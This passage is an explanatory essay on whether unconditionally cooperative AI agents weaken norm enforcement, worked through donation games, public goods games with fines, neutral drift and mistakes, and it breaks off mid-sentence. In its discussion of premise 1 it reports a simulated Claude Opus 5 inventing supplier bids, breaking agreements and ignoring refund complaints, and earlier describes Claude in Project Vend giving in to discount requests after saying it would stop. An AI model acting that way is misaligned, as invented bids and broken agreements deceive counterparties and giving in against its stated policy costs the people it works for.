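# Do unconditionally cooperative AI agents weaken norm enforcement in mixed populations?

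## The question, the games and the strategies

An unconditional cooperator cooperates in every interaction, whatever its partner has done. Game theorists call this strategy ALLC. It now matters in practice because companies deploy AI agents, programs built on language models that buy, sell and negotiate for people, and train them to be helpful to whoever is asking. Some of these agents may come close to ALLC. They enter a mixed population, where people and AI agents with different strategies deal with one another. Many members of that population enforce norms by refusing to deal with cheats, fining them, or spreading the word about them. The worry is that agents that cooperate with everyone make cheating worthwhile and so weaken the sanctions that deter it.

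### A buyer that pays every claim

Suppose a market has 100 buyers. After a delivery, a supplier may bill a surcharge for rush handling or special packing, and a dishonest supplier pads the bill. Padding earns the supplier 30 if the buyer pays without checking. If the buyer checks the claim against the delivery record, the supplier gets nothing extra and loses a later order worth 20. If 70 of the buyers check, a padded bill earns an average of 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 20 = −5, so a supplier who works this out will bill honestly.

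Now suppose 25 more buyers arrive, all of them purchasing agents that grant every claim, while the existing buyers behave as before. Checkers now make up 70 of 125 buyers, or 56%, so a padded bill earns the supplier an average profit of 0.44 × 30 − 0.56 × 20 = 2. The firms that use the agents pay surcharges they do not owe, a loss that follows from their own choice of agent. But the 70 checkers are also worse off, because they now receive padded bills that no supplier would have sent before.

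The calculation, like much of the argument, assumes that suppliers cannot tell one buyer from another. A supplier who can identify the agents will pad only their bills, and the checkers will notice nothing.

The numbers are invented, but real agents have shown something like this habit. In *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial, the AI company Anthropic let its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Customers, nearly all of them employees, talked Claude into giving them discount codes, used the codes to argue down prices it had already quoted, and got some goods for free, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned the point of an employee discount when nearly all the customers were employees, Claude agreed and announced that it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a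 helpful assistant had made it far too willing to give in.

In the second phase, covered in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic added a supervising agent, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic compared the models' outlook to that of "a friend who just wants to be nice". Neither agent was strictly an unconditional cooperator, since the supervisor turned down more than a hundred requests.

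AI agents have also begun to act for both buyers and sellers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf in an office marketplace for one week. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026) reported that the industry had still not agreed on how to handle fraud, refunds and returns when an agent does the shopping.

### The donation game, once and repeated

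Models reduce the problem to a choice about whether to help someone else at a cost to oneself. In the donation game, each of two players either cooperates, which gives the partner a benefit b at a cost c to the cooperator, or defects, which involves no cost or benefit, where b > c. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, give the payoffs to the row player as follows; the figures in brackets take b = 3 and c = 1.

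| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c (2) | −c (−1) |
| **Defect** | b (3) | 0 (0) |

A player earns c more by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. The game is therefore a simple case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the players meet only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

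In the repeated game, another round follows each round with probability d. A match lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average, so ten rounds if d = 0.9. Players can now respond to what their partner did. The best-known way of responding is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's last move. With the same b and c, and d = 0.9, the expected totals over a whole match come to:

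| Payoff to | against ALLC | against ALLD | against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** (always cooperates) | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| **ALLD** (always defects) | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | −1 | 20 |

ALLC (unconditional cooperation) and tit-for-tat earn the same with each other and with their own kind. Their results differ only against a defector, which gains 30 from ALLC but 3 from tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat also loses 1 to the defector, while ALLC loses 10. Withholding cooperation therefore sanctions the defector and leaves the player who does it better off, at least when that player is certain whom it is facing.

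*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ALLC by a different method. In its model of pairs of agents that learn by trial and error and remember one round, ALLD is always stable and ALLC is never an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat is also unstable in this model, so instability alone does not set ALLC apart. ALLC differs in how much defectors gain from it.

### A group game with fines

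Many norms protect a group, where a player cannot withhold cooperation from one cheat without withholding it from everyone. The public goods game models this situation. Each member of a group gets an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The pot grows by some factor, and all members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. In the version with a punishment stage, members then see how much each person gave and can pay to reduce someone else's payoff.

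Suppose four players hold 10 tokens each, and the pot doubles and is split equally. If all contribute everything, each ends with 20. If one player keeps their 10 tokens, the pot doubles from 30 to 60 and each player receives 15, so the free rider ends with 25. A fine costs the player who imposes it 1 token and takes 3 from the free rider.

| Contributors who fine the free rider | Free rider ends with | A contributor who fines ends with | A contributor who does not fine ends with |
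|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | – | 15 |
| 1 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| 2 | 19 | 14 | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | – |

Free riding becomes unprofitable once two contributors fine, because this leaves the free rider with 19 tokens, less than the 20 from contributing. If one of the three contributors is an AI agent that always gives its full ten tokens and never fines, the other two can still deter the free rider, but if two are such agents, the remaining contributor cannot. Measured by contributions alone, the agents are fully cooperative in both cases.

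The last two columns show why fining is hard to sustain even among people. A player who fines ends one token behind a player who leaves the fining to others. Economists call a player who cooperates but leaves punishment to others a second-order free rider.

### The strategies and how they spread

Norm enforcement here means any response that leaves someone worse off for breaking a norm, whether through withheld cooperation, costly punishment or loss of reputation. The strategies differ mainly in which of these they use.

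| Strategy | With a cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator (ALLC)** | cooperates | cooperates |
| **Defector (ALLD)** | defects | defects |
| **Reciprocator**, such as tit-for-tat | cooperates | withholds cooperation from those who defected against it |
| **Discriminator** | cooperates if the partner's reputation is good | refuses if the partner's reputation is bad |
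| **Punisher** | cooperates | pays a cost to reduce the defector's payoff |
| **Second-order free rider** | cooperates | leaves the cost of punishing to others |

The reciprocator relies on its own experience, while the discriminator relies on what others report and so can refuse to help a cheat it has never met. The discriminator also needs a rule for judging partners who have helped cheats, and reputation systems use different rules for this.

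In most of these models nobody reasons out the best strategy. People copy those who do better. Glynatsi and colleagues use a standard version: at intervals one member of the population, the learner, looks at another, the role model, and compares earnings. The learner then switches to the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (role model's payoff − learner's payoff)))

Here β is the selection intensity, which sets how strongly payoff differences affect who gets copied. At β = 0, the learner switches with probability 0.5 regardless of payoffs. If the role model earns 1 more, the learner switches with probability 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.99 when β = 5. Occasionally a learner instead picks a strategy at random, which keeps introducing new strategies.

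When two strategies earn the same payoff, as ALLC and tit-for-tat do when there are no defectors, the formula gives a probability of one half in both directions, and the strategies' shares of the population change by chance. This process is called neutral drift. In simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, it could make a population of reciprocators increasingly generous until defectors were able to return.

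An AI agent can be fixed, meaning that its designer chose its strategy and the strategy does not change with its payoff. A fixed cooperator can keep losing to defectors and still cooperate, as long as its owner keeps paying to run it. An adaptive agent, which usually represents a person in the models, may switch to whatever strategy earns more. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review work that places a few hard-coded agents in a population of adaptive ones, and they concede that this setup is far simpler than current autonomous systems.

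### What "nice" can mean

People call an agent nice for several different habits, most of which do not harm enforcement. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod used the word for a strategy that is never the first to defect. Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit programs to a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The winner, tit-for-tat, is nice in this sense, but it retaliates immediately. Axelrod began the project believing that a player should be slow to anger and came to believe the opposite, because the longer defections go unchallenged, the more likely the other player is to conclude that defection is worthwhile. The worry about ALLC extends this reasoning from a single pair to a population.

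An agent may also be nice by letting some defections pass. The models describe a strategy by its probability of cooperating in the first round, after the partner cooperated, and after the partner defected. The last probability, usually written q, is how often the agent lets a defection pass. Tit-for-tat has q = 0 and ALLC has q = 1. Generous tit-for-tat lies in between, overlooking a defection with some fixed probability. Reciprocity can withstand some generosity before defectors profit from it. The population's leniency is the probability that a partner cooperates after a defection, averaged over everyone the defector may meet next.

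Studies of language models also measure forgiveness, but they define it in different ways. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, look at cases where the partner defected and then cooperated again. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) counts any cooperation in the turn right after a defection. Tit-for-tat forgives by the first definition but never by the second. A high forgiveness score therefore means that a model is closer to ALLC only under the second definition.

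An agent is an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) only if it never responds to defection. Nobody can identify one by watching it deal with honest partners, because tit-for-tat produces the same record there. The test requires a partner who cheats repeatedly. Fontana and colleagues ran such a test on three models that are now old, in 100-round games against opponents that defected at random with a set frequency. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 mostly let defections go when opponents defected less than 30% of the time, and cooperated less with those that defected more often. Such a model would pass for ALLC in a market where cheating is rare, but not in one where it is common.

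Whether an agent pays to punish is also separate from whether it cooperates unconditionally. A reciprocator may stop dealing with a cheat but never spend a token on a fine. An agent that contributes to the common pot in every round, whatever the others do, can still be a punisher if it fines free riders afterwards. A claim that an agent leaves enforcement to others therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that it always cooperates.

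### Three measures of enforcement

"Weakening enforcement" can mean three things that a researcher could count: how often violations meet a sanction, how much a violator expects to lose, and how many enforcers the population needs for defection not to pay. In the market with the padded bills they come out like this:

| | 100 buyers | 100 buyers and 25 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Padded bills that meet a check | 70% | 56% |
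| Expected loss per padded bill | 14 | 11.2 |
| Checkers needed for padding not to pay | 60 | 75 |

The third line matters most. Padding becomes unprofitable when 60% of all buyers check, and since the agents never check, all the checkers have to come from the original hundred buyers. The market had ten more checkers than it needed before the agents arrived, and five too few afterwards. With 67 agents, there would be too few even if all hundred original buyers checked.

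The overall rate of cooperation can rise while all three of these measures get worse. Suppose 80 out of 100 people cooperate. Fifty unconditional cooperators then join, and five of the people who were cooperating start defecting because it has become advantageous. Now 125 out of 150 cooperate, so the rate has risen from 80% to 83%.

Cooperation among people may rise as well. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) modelled people who play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with each other and with fixed AI agents. "Samaritan" agents help everyone, including defectors; "Discriminatory" agents help only those who cooperate. In donation-game terms, a person who defects on a Samaritan gets b, which is c more than a cooperator gets, while a person who defects on a Discriminatory agent gets nothing. The sanction is weaker with Samaritans, but people cooperated more alongside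 them when selection intensity was low. At high intensity, people cooperated more alongside Discriminatory agents. People in this model can only cooperate or defect and cannot sanction anyone, so the results bear on cooperation but not on whether human enforcers give up.

### The argument in five premises

Put as a chain, the worry runs:

1. Some AI agents are unconditional cooperators.
2. Their presence raises the return to defection.
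3. They do not pay for sanctions.
4. Adaptive agents respond by defecting or by ceasing to enforce.
5. Nothing else makes up the loss.

If all five premises hold, adding such agents to a population weakens its norm enforcement. The first three are enough to dilute enforcement, as in the market where no checker changed a habit. The fourth turns dilution into decay, which can happen in two ways. People may start to defect, which raises violations, or enforcers may stop enforcing. In the second case violations may stay low for a long time, and the loss becomes visible only when somebody tests the rules.

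Premise 1 is an empirical claim about particular systems, and the overly generous AI shopkeepers of 2025 do not establish it for their successors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a later simulation by Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop trials, in which Claude Opus 5 ran a vending business for a simulated year. It made a record profit, but it also invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Models from the same family can be overly generous or uncooperative, depending on their training and on what their instructions reward.

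A laboratory result offers suggestive but partial support for premise 4. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas of *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), where partners could communicate in every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat among people who faced another person and unconditional cooperation among people who faced an AI. Unconditional cooperation in effect drops the threat of punishing defection. That is sensible with a machine that behaves well, but the premise also needs the same people to go easier on other people afterwards, which the experiment does not show.

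Premise 5 faces the most direct opposition. Han and colleagues cite models in which a small fraction of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation, and an experiment in which unconditional cooperators sustained cooperation among more self-interested people who might otherwise have defected. They add that the benefit depends on selection intensity and other factors. These findings can rescue a population with weakened sanctions only if something other than sanctions sustains cooperation. In the model by Booker and colleagues, imitation does this. People copy the Samaritan agents they see cooperating, most readily when they pay little attention to who earns more.

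## How much leniency reciprocity can bear

Premise 2, that unconditional cooperators (ALLC) raise the return to defection, clearly holds in the repeated donation game, where a defector gets 30 from an ALLC player and only 3 from a tit-for-tat player. But a population of reciprocators can include many unconditional cooperators before defection earns a higher payoff than cooperation.

### Where defection starts to pay

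Take a large population in which a share r plays tit-for-tat and the rest play ALLC. Everyone cooperates, so everyone earns (b − c)/(1 − d) per match. Then a single defector arrives. From a tit-for-tat player it gets b, all of it in the first round. From an ALLC player, who never stops giving, it gets b/(1 − d). Its average earnings are

r × b + (1 − r) × b/(1 − d)

and this exceeds what the others earn when

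r < c/(d × b)

With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, the limit is 1/2.7, or 37%. If 37% of the population reciprocates, the other 63% can cooperate unconditionally and a lone defector still gains nothing. The table gives the largest tolerable share of unconditional cooperators for other values.

| | d = 0.5 (2 rounds on average) | d = 0.9 (10 rounds) | d = 0.99 (100 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b = 1.5c** | none | 26% | 33% |
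| **b = 3c** | 33% | 63% | 66% |
| **b = 10c** | 80% | 89% | 90% |

Once partners expect to meet about ten times, longer relationships add little, and the leniency reciprocity can bear depends mostly on the value of cooperation relative to its cost. When d is below c/b, as in the top left cell, defection pays even if everybody reciprocates. *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) gives d > c/b as the basic condition for reciprocity.

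The 63% figure applies to a defector that treats all partners alike. A cheat that tests its partners first needs far fewer unconditional cooperators to come out ahead. One such cheat defects in round one and cooperates in round two. If the partner retaliates in round two, the cheat cooperates for the rest of the match; otherwise it defects from then on. With the same payoffs, it earns 29.1 from ALLC and 18.3 from tit-for-tat, not much less than the 20 an honest player gets. It does better than an honest player once unconditional cooperators exceed 16% of the population. Each tit-for-tat player it tests also earns about 2 less from the match, so the cheat harms even players it doesn't go on to exploit. Tester, an entry in Axelrod's second tournament, used a very similar strategy.

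### Everyone's leniency counts

Now remove the unconditional cooperators and let every reciprocator overlook a defection with probability q. A plain defector gets b in the first round and, on average, q × b in each later one. The same algebra shows that defection pays when

q > 1 − c/(d × b)

which is 63% again. To a defector who meets partners at random, a population where everyone forgives 63% of defections is worth exactly as much as one where 63% forgive everything and 37% forgive nothing. What matters is average leniency.

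The more defections reciprocators overlook, the fewer unconditional cooperators the population can hold. If they overlook a fifth of defections, it can hold 54% ALLC players instead of 63%. If they overlook a third, it can hold 44%, and if they overlook half, 26%. A designer who wants to know how many unconditional cooperators a market can hold therefore has to know how forgiving the other participants already are.

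### Neutral drift

So far the shares have stood still. In the evolutionary models they move, and they can cross the limit without anyone doing anything wrong.

Suppose one player in a population of 100 tit-for-tat players switches at random to ALLC. With no defectors, both strategies still earn 20 per match, so the number of ALLC players takes a random walk. Most of these walks soon return to zero, but about one in 63 reaches 63 players first. Nothing pushes the number back down along the way, because the ability to retaliate earns nothing when nobody defects. Everyone still cooperates at that point, but the next player who tries defecting will earn more than by cooperating.

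What happens next depends on how far the drift has gone. The research institute IIASA distinguishes three outcomes when defectors enter a mix of discriminating and indiscriminate altruists: they die out at once, they take over, or they win a Pyrrhic victory that leads back to a mix they cannot invade. All three also occur in the donation game under replicator dynamics, the usual model for very large populations, in which strategies that earn more than the average grow and the others shrink. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, the results are:

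| Reciprocators when defectors arrive | What happens to the defectors | Reciprocators afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | die out | 40% |
| 30% | rise to about 4% of the population, then die out | 46% |
| 10% | rise to about 79%, then die out | 99% |
| 5% | take over | 0% |

The defectors in the middle rows do well while they can exploit unconditional cooperators, but those cooperators earn the least of all and become rarer. Soon the defectors meet mostly reciprocators and each other. Tit-for-tat then earns more than defection as long as it makes up more than 1/18 of the population, about 5.6%. The same threshold separates recovery from collapse in the table.

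Defection therefore becomes advantageous at the 37% line, but cooperation may survive well past it. The recovery depends on exploited players giving up unconditional cooperation, which an agent with a fixed strategy never does.

### Cycles

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied unconditional cooperation (ALLC), unconditional defection (ALLD) and tit-for-tat in finite populations, where chance matters. They slightly reduced tit-for-tat's payoff because it is more complicated, and let every strategy mutate into the other two at the same rate. The population cycled from ALLD to tit-for-tat to ALLC and back to ALLD. The time average could be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat, even though ALLD was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy where, if everyone plays it, anyone who switches alone does worse.

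The running example shows how this can happen. In it, 100 players copy each other by the rule given earlier, with a weak selection intensity of β = 0.1, and new strategies appear so rarely that each dies out or takes over before the next one arrives. A single tit-for-tat player then has about a 5% chance of taking over a population of defectors. A single unconditional cooperator has a 1% chance of taking over a population of tit-for-tat players, the same as under pure drift, while a single defector has a 64% chance of taking over a population of unconditional cooperators. The population stays longest with the strategies that are hardest to replace, so it spends about 82% of the time at tit-for-tat, 17% at defection and 1% at unconditional cooperation.

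These figures are somewhat reassuring about drift. Unconditional cooperators do allow defectors to spread, but only rarely, and reciprocators come back fairly soon.

### Mistakes

This reassurance depends heavily on reciprocators never defecting by accident. If one of two tit-for-tat players does, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat* (Baek, Yi and Jeong, 2017) shows that in an endless match, the four possible outcomes of a round become equally common, so two tit-for-tat players average (b − c)/2 per round, half of what full cooperation would bring. This holds however small the error rate is, as long as it is above zero.

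An ALLC player ignores an accidental defection, so no cycle of retaliation starts. Selection then favors unconditional cooperation, which would otherwise spread only by drift. The effect is large even in short matches. With ten rounds on average and 1% of moves going wrong, tit-for-tat players earn 18.3 from each other, while an ALLC player among them earns 19.5. According to the formula of Baek and colleagues, with b = 3 and c = 1, a population without defectors settles at about 99% ALLC. Defectors can easily invade such a population.

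Repeating the calculation for 100 players with the 1% of mistakes changes the picture completely.

| Share of time spent at | No mistakes | 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 82% | 27% |
| **Defection (ALLD)** | 17% | 69% |
| **Unconditional cooperation (ALLC)** | 1% | 4% |

Unconditional cooperation (ALLC) is still rare, but it is now about ten times as likely to take over from tit-for-tat as it would be by drift alone, and every takeover soon ends in defection.

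Any other cost that falls only on reciprocators has a similar effect. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point to the effort of watching and interpreting a partner's moves. In their model of an infinitely large population without mutation, any such cost, however small, leads to universal defection. When they added mutation, cooperation could persist in cycles. Mutation from one strategy to one other was enough, even if it only turned tit-for-tat players into unconditional cooperators. However, the cycles appeared only for some combinations of cost and mutation rate, and a population that started close to universal defection could stay there.

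### Some generosity protects against more

The obvious fix is to forgive some accidents but not all. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, Nowak and Sigmund (1992) simulated competition among many random strategies, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected. Defectors prospered first, at the expense of the most trusting strategies. Once the trusting strategies were gone, a small group close to tit-for-tat grew and displaced the defectors. That group then lost ground to generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about a third of defections.

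The figure of one third comes from Axelrod's payoffs. For the donation game, the formula for the best level of generosity gives 1 − c/b, which is the leniency limit derived above for a match that never ends. Generous tit-for-tat at this level is about as lenient as it can be without rewarding defection, so it leaves no room for players who are even more lenient.

Even a more modest generosity removes most of the problem with mistakes. If reciprocators in the ten-round example overlook a third of defections, they earn 19.5 from each other, and an ALLC player among them has an advantage of only 0.11 per match, compared with 1.23 against strict tit-for-tat. ALLC players are therefore much less likely to replace slightly lenient reciprocators. But this leniency also lowers the share of unconditional cooperators the population can hold from 63% to 44%, as shown above.

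Generosity also has to come at the right time. When players sometimes make mistakes, a strict tit-for-tat player has about a 1 in 26 chance of taking over a population of 100 defectors, while a player who overlooks a third of defections has less than a 1 in 40,000 chance. This fits Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, where the strict strategy had to clear out the defectors before the generous one could spread.

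Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, note that it corrects mistakes and also resists drift towards unconditional cooperation. It resists drift because it exploits unconditional cooperators. If a win-stay-lose-shift player defects on one by accident, the result is good, so it goes on defecting. Unconditional cooperators then earn less than the win-stay-lose-shift players around them and cannot spread by chance. Yet win-stay-lose-shift is rather lenient towards a steady defector, cooperating every other round. In the running example, it can share the population with at most 30% unconditional cooperators before defection becomes advantageous.

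### No strategy is safe from drift

Drift from tit-for-tat to ALLC is one case of a general weakness of pure strategies. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that when future rounds matter enough, no pure strategy can resist every possible combination of newcomers. For any strategy there is another that behaves identically towards it but differently towards some third strategy. If the third strategy is also present, the second can earn more than the first and spread.

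In one standard example, suspicious tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats enter a population of tit-for-tat players. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Ordinary tit-for-tat falls into alternating retaliation with it and earns about 8.9 in the running example. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores the opening defection and earns 17. A few suspicious players are therefore enough to give the more lenient strategy an edge. Once tit-for-two-tats has spread, suspicious players earn 21 against it, more than the 20 that everyone else gets.

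García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this two-step entry an indirect invasion. A strategy that performs as well as the existing one drifts in, and then a third strategy enters that could not have entered alone. They simulated populations whose strategies could be any finite automaton, a small machine that moves between internal states according to what the partner does. Mutations added or removed states and changed their moves or the links between states, so any strategy of this kind could eventually appear. With b = 3, c = 1 and an average of four rounds per match, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the transitions out of equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100% at 1,000.

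Drift also destabilizes defection. In a population of defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat can spread by chance because it behaves like everyone else, defecting first and then copying its opponent's defection. If a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds then appears, the suspicious players reciprocate, and the cooperative strategy takes over. García and van Veelen conclude that cleverer strategies would not stop the cycling, because a population can evolve away from any strategy.

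If populations can move from cooperation to defection and back, the amount of cooperation depends on which move is easier, and models differ on this. With three strategies and no mistakes, Imhof and colleagues found that populations spent nearly all their time at tit-for-tat. With automata of every kind, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, found defection substantially more common than cooperation. Part of the difference comes from assumptions about which mutations are likely. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) re-examined classic results that assumed all mutations to be equally likely, including results on reciprocal strategies, and found less cooperation under other reasonable mutation patterns.

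Even a clear penalty for complexity does not keep populations at defection. In *In and out of equilibrium II*, van Veelen and García (2012) penalized each strategy for its number of internal states. Universal defection became the only evolutionarily stable strategy because its automaton needs just one state. But when the penalty was small, strategies that did almost as well still drifted in, and simulated populations kept leaving defection and returning to it.

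Drift is therefore a good reason not to expect reciprocity to last forever, but it gives no reason to think that unconditional cooperators leave a population worse off on average. Whether they do depends on error rates, which strategies people try, and who is there to retaliate against.

### A steady supply of defectors

The drift argument needs a period without defectors, which few real populations have. Writing about reputation-based helping, Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999), in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*, pointed out that some individuals cannot help, for instance because they are ill or lack the means. These individuals go on failing to help whatever the consequences for them, so there is always someone against whom it is beneficial to discriminate. Sherratt and Roberts (2001), in *The importance of phenotypic defectors in stabilizing reciprocal altruism*, made the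 same point about repeated dealings between the same partners.

Suppose 5% of the population always defects and everyone else plays either tit-for-tat or ALLC. Tit-for-tat loses 1 to each defector and ALLC loses 10, so tit-for-tat averages 18.95 over all partners and ALLC averages 18.5. Selection between the two is then no longer neutral. With β = 1, an ALLC player who compares earnings with a tit-for-tat player switches with probability 0.61, and the reverse switch has probability 0.39. Over many comparisons, a bias of that size keeps unconditional cooperation rare.

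The same remedy is much weaker against mistakes. If 1% of moves are mistakes, defectors must make up about 12% of the population before strict tit-for-tat does as well as an ALLC player in that population. If reciprocators overlook a third of defections, about 2% is enough. A little forgiveness and a few unconditional defectors together keep conditional cooperation worthwhile, where either alone may fail.

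Frequent attempts at cheating have a similar effect to permanent cheats. Defectors who arrive while reciprocators are above the 37% threshold lose, but until they disappear they reduce ALLC players' payoffs more than reciprocators'. The danger is a long period without defectors, when nothing stops leniency from drifting upwards. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) supports the general idea that a regular inflow of other strategies can help cooperation as well as disturb it.

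### Who meets whom

All of these limits assume that a defector meets partners at random. Often like meets like instead, because people deal with their neighbours and copy them too. Let α be the extra probability that a player meets someone with its own strategy. A rare defector then wastes a share α of its matches on other defectors, and defection pays only when the reciprocators' share falls below

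(c − α × b)/(d × b × (1 − α))

With α = 0, as in a market that pairs strangers at random, the limit is 37%, as before. It drops to 29% with α = 0.1 and to 19% with α = 0.2, so up to 81% of the population can be unconditional cooperators. At α = 1/3 it reaches zero, and even a population made entirely of unconditional cooperators keeps defectors out. In simulations by van Veelen, García and colleagues, a small amount of such sorting turned frequent defection into high cooperation, mostly by conditional strategies.

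Fixed neighbourhoods are less reliable than this suggests, because their effect depends on how strategies spread. Ohtsuki and Nowak placed reciprocators and defectors on a network where each player deals only with a few neighbours. When matches average two rounds, reciprocators in a randomly mixing population resist a few defectors if b is more than 2c. With three neighbours each, the threshold falls to 1.55c if a random player drops its strategy and its neighbours' strategies compete to replace it. The threshold rises to 2.5c if a player compares itself with a single neighbour, as in the copying rule used here. Under either rule, though, if cooperation is valuable enough, selection favours reciprocators with few neighbours over defectors however rare the reciprocators are, which is impossible under random mixing.

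Unconditional cooperators also fare differently when players interact with neighbours. In *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, players on a grid adopted the strategy of their best-scoring neighbour. When nobody made mistakes, defectors spread briefly and then tit-for-tat predominated. Szolnoki and Perc gave players on a grid five strategies. When players could only imitate their neighbours, unconditional cooperation died out whatever the payoffs. Where the temptation to defect was strong, the surviving strategies replaced each other in a cycle: win-stay-lose-shift displaced tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat displaced defectors, and defectors displaced win-stay-lose-shift. Unconditional cooperators survived only when players could also try strategies that none of their neighbours used, and even then only where defection was tempting enough to end the dominance of win-stay-lose-shift.

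## Costly punishment and those who leave it to others

Reciprocators punish a cheat by withholding cooperation, which in a group with a common pot also hurts the honest members. A fine hurts only the cheat, but the player who imposes it pays something extra, whereas withholding a contribution saves money.

### One defector among five

Suppose five players can each put 1 into a pot. The pot triples and they share it equally, so each contribution pays 0.6 to every player, including the one who made it. If all five contribute, each gains 2. A defector, who contributes nothing, saves 1 but loses 0.6, and so ends up 0.4 better off whatever the others do. After seeing the contributions, any contributor can pay 0.1 to fine a defector 0.3.

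| Response to one defector | Defector gains | Each player who responds gains | Each other contributor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2.4 | – | 1.4 |
| **One player stops contributing** | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| **One player fines** | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| **Two players fine** | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Withholding one contribution hurts the defector as much as two fines, but it also takes 0.6 from each of the three honest players. If they respond by withholding too, contributions collapse.

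Deterring defection takes at least two punishers among the other four players. With two, a defector gets 1.8, less than the 2 it would get by contributing. If groups form at random and a share p of the population punishes, a defector meets 4p punishers on average and expects to lose 4p × 0.3 = 1.2p. This exceeds the 0.4 gained by defecting only if more than a third of the population punishes.

The required share of punishers varies a lot with the size of the fine. If each fine were 1 instead of 0.3, 10% would be enough. In the two-player game of *Why Punish?*, two cooperators earn 75 each, while a free rider earns 87.5 against a cooperator who doesn't punish and 67.5 against a punisher. Free riding therefore earns less than cooperating only if punishers make up more than 62.5% of the population.

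### Whom the agent replaces

An AI agent that always contributes to the pot and never fines adds 0.6 to the earnings of every other player, defectors and contributors alike, so the gap between them stays at 0.4. Its contributions therefore do not make defection more tempting, unlike ALLC's cooperation in the repeated donation game. The agent's effect on deterrence depends on whether it replaces someone who used to punish.

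In a large hypothetical population, 40% of members punish, 40% contribute without punishing and 20% defect. AI agents then replace a tenth of all members.

| Agents replace | Punishers left | Expected fine for defecting | Punisher's expected cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 40% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| **Punishers** | 30% | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| **Contributors who do not punish** | 40% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
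| **Defectors** | 40% | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| **A tenth of each type** | 36% | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The expected fine is lower than the 0.4 gained by defecting only in the second row. If the agents replace defectors, the fine stays the same and punishing costs half as much, because there are fewer people to punish. Enforcement becomes easier for everyone else when a firm that used to dodge its share of a joint cost sends an agent that always pays, but it becomes weaker when a firm uses the same agent to replace an employee who used to pursue cheats.

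The last row also applies when agents join a population without replacing anyone and come to make up a tenth of it. With these numbers, deterrence lasts until agents reach a sixth of the population.

These are averages over random groups. If groups stay together and their members know one another, a would-be defector can count the punishers it faces. About 52% of players have at least two punishers among their four partners when 40% of the population punishes, but only about 35% do when 30% punishes. In a stable group, replacing a punisher makes no difference if the group has more punishers than it needs to deter defection, and removes deterrence altogether if it has just enough.

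### What people do when they can fine

The example assumes that some people will pay to punish. Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested this assumption in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* with 112 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The experimenters reshuffled the groups every round in some sessions ("strangers") and kept them together in others ("partners"). To punish, a player assigned points to someone, and each point cut that person's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4 and ten cost 30.

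If everybody cared only about money, and knew this of everybody else, nobody would buy points and nobody would contribute. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

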